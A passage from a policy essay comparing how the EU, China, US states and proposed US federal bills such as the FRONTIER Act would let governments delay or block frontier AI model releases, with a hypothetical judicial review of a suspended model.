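- In a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable.
- In a test with at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
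- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

The last pair stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The developer then sends its self-assessment, lists of blocked keywords and test questions to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials there try the service before passing the file to the national office. If the filing is approved, the service gets a filing number and appears on a public list. A company that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

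The waiting time is hard to predict. A related rule on recommendation algorithms gives officials 30 working days once the papers are complete, but no published deadline covers the whole generative AI procedure. Practitioners commonly cite several months. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, 168 days later, but this case was unusual because the Measures took effect only on 15 August. The CAC counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year.

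The Measures require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. They don't explicitly require official consent before launch, and the rule on algorithms allows companies to file up to ten working days after a service starts. In practice, companies wait for their filing number before launching, so China has an element of de facto licensing in addition to its written rules.

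A company whose filing stalls has few good remedies. Chinese law lets people ask the government to reconsider an official decision and then sue. But officials can keep asking for corrections without ever refusing, which leaves no decision to contest. It is also doubtful whether a court would treat a "filing" like a licence. A complaint against a national ministry normally goes first to that same ministry, and the courts operate under the Communist Party's leadership. A company that launches without filing risks an order to suspend its service.

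The Chinese system regulates what a chatbot says much more strictly than what a model can do. The 2024 standard mentions malware and biological weapons as dangers to watch, but sets no pass mark for them. A version of Heron that answered political questions correctly might pass even if it could take over a company's network. The filing requirement also applies to services, so it doesn't clearly stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

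Some Chinese experts would have release rules focus more on dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends that developers test for these capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report's international group of contributors, many of them from Chinese companies and institutes. Like the European Act, the report leaves out military uses.

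### Auditors in Illinois and California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires Larkfield to publish a safety framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks. By the time it launches Heron, Larkfield must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and describing the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must report any serious safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

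Larkfield doesn't have to wait for an answer to any of this. SB 53 gives no official the power to block a launch, though the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, for example if Larkfield breaks its own framework. If a company expects to lose $10 million for each week of delay, the penalty alone won't make it wait.

The weakness of SB 53 is that Larkfield largely reports on itself. Illinois's SB 315 brings in independent auditors to deal with this. An auditor can look at internal records and find that Larkfield skipped a test it claims to have run, which an official reading the published report would miss. But an audit checks the company's conduct rather than approving a particular model, and the Illinois approach doesn't appear to give the auditor or a state official a veto over release.

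California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to set safety standards and certify developers' models against them. Certification would be voluntary. A developer sued for injury or damage could argue in its defence that its model was certified at the time. A private body could refuse to certify a model, but the developer could still release it, though without this defence if sued.

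This gives developers a reason to accept scrutiny without giving officials control over launches. Verifiers could compete for customers by being lenient, because developers choose and pay them. The attorney general can withdraw a verifier's designation, though probably only after its poor work has come to light. Critics also disliked the defence itself, since an injured person could lose a case because of a private company's certificate.

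The 2025 version of AB 1405 requires auditors to enrol with a state agency before they carry out audits under state law mandates. It also gives people a way to report misconduct and restricts auditors from taking jobs with companies they have recently audited. The agency can affect who audits Larkfield, but the bill gives it no say over Heron.

Auditors can also protect a developer from the state. If officials ask for a delay because they think Heron's safeguards are weak, Larkfield can show them an independent auditor's assessment. That helps only if the auditor has recently tested Heron itself, because an annual review of Larkfield's procedures could easily have ended before Heron existed.

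### The six tests applied

The six tests measure how far a procedure binds the government, so a state with no power over releases easily passes several of them. The entries for US states are based on SB 53 because it is in force and its enforcement rules are clear. Adding auditors would change little in the table, since they constrain the developer far more than the government.

| Test | European Union | China | US states |
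|---|---|---|---|
| Published criterion | Partly. The Act is public, but "necessary and appropriate" is a vague standard for a recall. | Partly. The pass marks are public, but some political content rules are open to wide interpretation. | Yes. The law lists the developer's duties, and no official applies a separate test for release. |
| Deadline after which release may proceed | Yes for an ordinary launch, which needs no consent. No for an emergency block, which has no fixed end. | No. There is no published limit for the whole filing, and silence doesn't count as consent. | Yes. Nobody's consent is needed, so a developer can launch once it has published its report. |
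| Written reasons | Yes. Officials must state the grounds for a measure, even if they hear the company only afterwards. | Partly. The algorithm rules require reasons when papers are incomplete, but officials can keep asking for changes. | Yes, in effect. The attorney general has to set out the case in court to get a penalty. |
| Decider separate from the agencies that use the model | Mostly. The AI Office isn't a spy agency, but the Commission also promotes European AI and gets cyber advice from ENISA. | No. The CAC also controls online speech, and the police ministry helped issue the rules. | Mostly. The attorney general enforces the law and has no cyber-defence or intelligence role. |
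| Appeal to an independent body | Yes, but slowly. EU courts can annul a decision, though a judgment may come after the model is out of date. | Weak. A stalled filing may leave nothing to appeal, and the courts are under party leadership. | Yes. Only a court can impose the penalty, so a judge hears the dispute before the developer pays. |
| Report to the legislature | Partly. Parliament can question the Commission, but the Act doesn't require a report on each request to a developer. | No. The Measures contain no duty to report filings or informal requests to the legislature. | Partly. The emergency office must report on incidents each year from 2027, but not on officials' requests for delay. |

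## Procedures that would bind the government

Governments already block sales and suppress inventions on security grounds, often using secret evidence, but some of the laws that allow this also limit how they do it. American foreign-investment review has fixed deadlines, American patent law offers compensation for suppressed inventions, and British surveillance law requires ministers to get a judge's approval. A release procedure for AI models could include all three safeguards, though none restrains the state completely.

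### Foreign investment and the Ralls case

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments that the Treasury chairs, examines whether foreign purchases of American businesses threaten national security. Once the committee accepts notice of a deal, it has 45 days to review the deal. If concerns remain, it gets another 45 days to investigate, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal, so the process should take at most 120 days. The Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat but has no vote and no role in policy.

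If time is running out and the committee still has concerns, the buyer can reset these deadlines by withdrawing its notice and filing it again. Nippon Steel did this in September 2024 while trying to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the deal, with conditions, in June, about 18 months after the companies had announced it. A 30-day limit on model testing could fail in the same way if officials suggested on day 29 that Larkfield submit Heron again.

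The leading court case, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), concerns a company's access to the evidence against it. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects near a navy training site in Oregon in 2012, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. Ralls had put its case to CFIUS without seeing the evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this violated the company's constitutional right to due process, and that the government should have told Ralls about the official action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that they could still review the procedure.

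Ralls didn't get to keep the wind farms and settled with the government in 2015. No judge considered whether the projects were a threat. The ruling also doesn't give companies access to classified evidence, so it helps them much less when most of the government's case is secret.

Larkfield might cite *Ralls* against an order to stop selling Heron, since it owns the model as Ralls owned the projects. That argument would be weaker if the order stopped only foreign sales, because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries.

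### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows defence agencies the applications that might affect national security. If an agency head decides that publication would be harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can be imprisoned for two years.

An order lasts for up to a year. The agency can renew it any number of times, as long as it decides each time that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or declared national emergency, orders last until some months after the war or emergency ends. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, but the patent office issues only around a hundred new ones a year, so most of them must be renewals. An inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the patent office.

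The act is unusual in offering compensation for the harm that secrecy causes and for the government's use of the invention. If the agency and the inventor can't agree on a sum, the agency can immediately pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But inventors have to prove an actual loss, which is difficult for a product that no customer has seen.

If the government had to pay Larkfield for each week it delayed Heron, officials would have a reason to keep delays short. They might also hesitate to stop a dangerous model, and taxpayers could have to compensate a company whose poor safeguards had caused the delay. A statute could deny compensation in that last case, but the government and the company would then argue about whose fault the delay was.

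### What a judge adds to a minister's approval

Under the "double lock" in Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept someone's messages normally needs a judge's approval before it takes effect. The minister first decides that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that conclusion.

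The Act requires the commissioner to review the minister's decision on the principles of judicial review, rather than make it afresh. Critics feared that commissioners would therefore approve anything that wasn't irrational, and the head commissioner said in 2018 that such a weak test would not be an adequate safeguard. At the least, officials have to persuade a judge who doesn't work for the minister, in writing and before they act. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the head commissioner to decide.

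In an emergency, the minister can issue a warrant immediately, but it lapses unless a commissioner approves it by the end of the third working day after it is issued. A commissioner who refuses can order the agencies to destroy what they have collected.

The double lock's weakness is that the judge hears only the government's side. The target usually doesn't know about the warrant, so can't correct mistakes in it. Refusals are rare, but outsiders can't tell whether that's because the applications are good or the commissioners are lenient. The Act's secret notices to technology companies also need a commissioner's approval. In 2025 the Home Office reportedly used one to demand access to Apple customers' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for backups in Britain. The public never saw the government's reasons. A developer would know that officials wanted to suspend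 its model, so a judge could hear from both sides.

### Five proposals for AI models

The most detailed American proposal began in June 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) (in Russian), the draft would establish CAISI by statute and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft also covers subjects as distant as workforce development. In July the sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

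Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The other three proposals aren't bills. They are Anthropic's call for a statutory power to block unsafe models, Dean Ball's plan for certified auditors, and a paper by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

| Proposal | Who decides | By when | On what evidence | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
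|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of 90 days | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing in the department, then a federal court | In the House; sponsors are revising it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Energy Department tests, with no express power to reject a model | No limit on testing | Classified tests, plus code and weights on request | No special procedure | Apparently still in committee |
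| Anthropic | The government | Left open | Tests against safety standards | A fair process, details left open | Policy position |
| Ball | Certified auditors, who judge the company | No wait for each model | The company's own safety framework | Unclear | Essay |
| *Who Can Say No?* | A named person at the company, later an outside supervisor as well | A rule the company publishes in advance | A record of each decision | Fast appeal, no fixed period | Paper; no known adopter |

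#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict one that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as helping someone develop a cyber weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. An order would work like this:

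1. The Secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect at once and lapses after 45 days at most.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then disclose the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but needs a new finding based on current facts each time.
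5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and must set a timetable within ten days of the challenge.

The Secretary must send Congress a copy of each order within three days. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private verifiers. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

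The bill's procedure is much better than the letter Anthropic received in June, but it might not have ended the restrictions any sooner. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, well short of the 45 days before an ordinary challenge would be possible. The hearing wouldn't be independent, because the Secretary or an officer he picked would conduct it. The Secretary would still run the department that tests models and controls their export, so the bill fails the test of separating the decision-maker from the agencies involved.

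The definition of risk weakens what was probably Anthropic's best argument. Information a model provides doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the public can get it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic had shown that eight models could write the disputed exploit, but all eight are foundation models. Anthropic could still have argued that the help was "publicly available", a phrase that appears elsewhere in the definition.

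The strongest restraint on the state is a clause making this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any official, "including the President", can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any action that bypassed the procedure. But the clause applies only if that risk was a substantial part of the reason for the action. In June Lutnick cited the danger from foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could claim that this is a different ground. The clause might cover a phone call asking for a delay, since it refers to "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. However, its main sanction is to make such an action unenforceable, which would change little in this case because a request is already unenforceable.

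Parts of the bill give officials more power than they now have. An order can stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. It can also apply to particular people, so the Secretary could use it to choose the developer's customers. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the bill would do little about the NSA's use of a model.

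Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported ten days later that the new text was still unpublished, so the emergency provisions could still change. Vedomosti reports that House Republicans hope to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If they don't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

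In the new Congress, Democrats will control the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but considers their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican is president.

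A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers a system offered to others only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it might not cover Heron at launch unless earlier versions count. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the two departments could go to court over whether the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause overrides the other law.

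#### Testing as a condition of launch

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't expressly let the department reject a model, so Larkfield could in theory launch Heron even after a very poor test result.

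Officials might be able to block a model without a power to reject it, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and the department could keep asking for more material. Larkfield would then have to work out whether it had complied, and would face a large daily fine if it was wrong. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it expired with the previous Congress.

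#### Anthropic, Ball and "Who Can Say No?"

Anthropic's call for a fair and transparent process came only partly from the dispute over Fable 5. Wang's *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) summarises a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for outside testing and for blocking or reversing a release that fails high safety standards. A developer's willingness to accept a veto over its own products is significant. But a large company can afford tests whose cost would ruin a small competitor, and the details that would make the process fair are still missing.

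Under Ball's plan, certified auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks instead of clearing individual launches. In a post quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, he also says that frontier AI is clearly interstate commerce and deserves a federal law that overrides state rules. His plan gives officials few chances to interfere, but a company could pass its audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The FRONTIER Act also uses private verifiers, but has them judge whether the framework is adequate.

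Rosenbacke and colleagues first propose steps a company could take next week without a new law. It would keep a register of consequential decisions, recording who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened. It would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The company would announce in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

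The clocks are meant to show what the paper calls review debt. Suppose Larkfield builds Heron in 120 days, a full check takes 150, and work on the next model starts as soon as Heron is finished. The next model will be complete before the check ends, and may have inherited problems that nobody had found. A long review can still be a bad one, so the paper doesn't treat any ratio between the clocks as safe.

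Later, a contract would let an outside supervisor stop certain steps. A short emergency stop would lapse unless an independent body extended it, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. The paper does not specify how long the stop or the appeal would last. It also concedes that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and that lasting oversight will need a statute. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

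The register may be more useful for the state than for the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues want one for every government programme that deploys frontier systems, and would let officials classify a record's contents but not its existence. If the register also covered requests to developers, an official who asked Larkfield for three more weeks would have to record a name, a date and a reason.

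### Does a statutory veto restrain the state or strengthen it?

Officials already use a veto over releases that no statute describes, as they did with GPT-5.6. A statutory veto could leave them with less power than they have now, because a statute can set a standard, a deadline and a way to appeal, and a court can enforce them. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but thinks the current discretion could become permanent without public rules.

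The opposing argument is that rules also make a power easier to use. In *Youngstown*, the steel-seizure case, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its greatest when Congress has authorised the action. A court might well strike down an improvised ban on Heron today, but if a statute authorised the ban, the court would mostly ask whether the Secretary had followed the required steps. An official who phones Larkfield to ask for a delay would also be more convincing with a statute to cite. A later Congress could also repeal the deadlines but keep the veto.

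A fairer procedure could delay releases more in total. Suppose developers launch ten major models a year. Without a statute, officials stop two of them for 18 days each, for a total of 36 days. With a fairer procedure set by statute, they stop five for ten days each, for a total of 50 days. The procedure treats each developer better but increases the total delay. Whether that is a bad result depends on how many of the three additional models were dangerous.

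The case for giving the public the final say over release starts with a comparison to drugs and aircraft. Their makers don't decide alone when they are safe enough, because much of the harm from a mistake falls on people who had no part in the decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, called "release gate regulation", in which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model. If the results weren't good enough, regulators could demand more tests, more safeguards or more training. Competition strengthens the argument, since a company that waits voluntarily may lose customers to one that doesn't.

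The comparison with drug regulation works only partly. Without an agreed test of a model's safety, regulators would have to make up the standard as they went along, and decisions made that way are the most easily influenced by favouritism and politics. The government could also use the models it reviews for spying, which isn't true of drugs. Belfield assumes that frontier training will stay expensive and confined to a few companies, and admits that his proposals would be much less compelling otherwise.

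One argument for leaving release decisions to developers is that they know their models best, can withdraw a hosted one within hours, and can be liable for some of the harm. Leaving the decision to them also limits the government's power over the industry. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even the voluntary review could become gatekeeping that favours established companies and gives future administrations too much leverage over developers. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows this worry is realistic.

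Developers can't take back model weights once they have published them, and liability does little to deter a company that couldn't pay for the damage. The chief executives of several large developers said in September that the industry needs to slow down, which weakens the claim that companies can manage releases alone.

Wang argues that strong control over releasing the most capable models may be justified, but that the organisation using a model should have the final say over what it does there. A hospital, for example, would decide whether Heron may change a patient's record. Wang has an interest in this answer, having earlier proposed a system for controlling such actions. Still, dividing authority this way means that a release veto needs to prevent only the bad uses of a model that its users can't prevent themselves.

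The case for a state veto is strongest for rare emergencies and weakest for routine approval of every launch. An emergency power can restrain the state if it replaces improvised tools such as export controls and phone calls, covers the grounds officials actually use, and expires by default. If Congress added it but left those tools in place, the state would only gain power.

### The June order under a procedure that meets all six tests

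Suppose Congress had passed such a law before June 2026. The rules below are invented, and they apply whichever security ground officials give:

- *Criterion.* Officials can suspend a model only if people can repeatedly get past its safeguards and it then gives serious help with an attack that other available models and tools don't.
- *Deadline.* A suspension lapses after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The first extension lasts 14 days and the second, which is the last, 30 days. After that the model returns unless the government has won a full trial.
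- *Reasons.* The order explains itself in writing. Secret parts go to the judge and to a lawyer for the developer who has a security clearance.
- *Decider.* A small civilian office issues the order. It doesn't use models for spying or defence, promote exports or run the tests.
- *Appeal.* The judge hears both sides, with technical advisers who work for neither. A higher court must rule on an appeal within seven days.
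- *Reporting.* Congress gets every order and request within three days. As De Mooy suggests, a failure to report goes to an inspector general or to Congress.

The events up to the evening of 12 June are as Anthropic and officials described them, apart from the work of the civilian office. What follows is hypothetical.

*Before Friday 12 June.* After Amazon's report, officials make their request and Anthropic refuses. The office records the request and sends it to Congress.

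At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the office suspends Fable 5's help with finding and exploiting software flaws. It cites Amazon's report and explains what would end the suspension. Anthropic sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 keeps working for everything else. The order has no nationality restriction, so the company doesn't need to check passports. Mythos 5 stays available to its trusted partners because nobody has claimed they are misusing it.

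On Saturday 13 June, Anthropic receives Amazon's examples and the government's test results. CAISI begins trying the same technique on much harder software, an experiment that would settle most of the dispute.

On Sunday 14 June, Anthropic replies that other models can write the same exploit, and the office answers that easy examples don't show how much the technique could do.

On Monday 15 June, the judge questions both sides and CAISI's testers. If the technique worked only on easy examples, the criterion isn't met and the suspension ends at 5:21 p.m., 15 days before Lutnick actually lifted the controls. If Fable 5 broke into a hard target that the other models couldn't, the judge extends the suspension to 29 June. Either way, Congress gets the order and the judge's reasons.

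Suppose the judge extended the suspension and, on Monday 22 June, Anthropic has a new classifier that blocks the technique. CAISI has two days to test it. If it works, the condition for lifting the order is met and Fable 5 returns in full on 24 June.

*Monday 29 June.* If the classifier failed, the government has to bring new evidence to get the last extension, which runs to 29 July. Repeating what it said on 15 June isn't enough.

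The suspension might therefore have lasted about as long as the real one if the evidence was bad for Anthropic. But most customers would have barely noticed, defenders would have kept Mythos 5, and outsiders would have learned whether the technique worked on hard targets.

The judge's decision on 15 June is the difficult part. Suppose a 14-day extension costs $100 million, and a real bypass would cause $2 billion of damage in that time. The extension is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the bypass is real. A judge who reasons this way will grant extensions on fairly weak evidence, so the first deadline alone won't return many models to use. The standard of proof should therefore rise with each extension, from reasonable suspicion on the third day to proof on the seventeenth that the danger is more likely real than not. Some dangerous models would then return to use because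 the government had run out of time to prove its case.

Anthropic could also have agreed to the request before 12 June to avoid a public fight. No judge would then have heard the case, and the register entry would have been the only record of the request.
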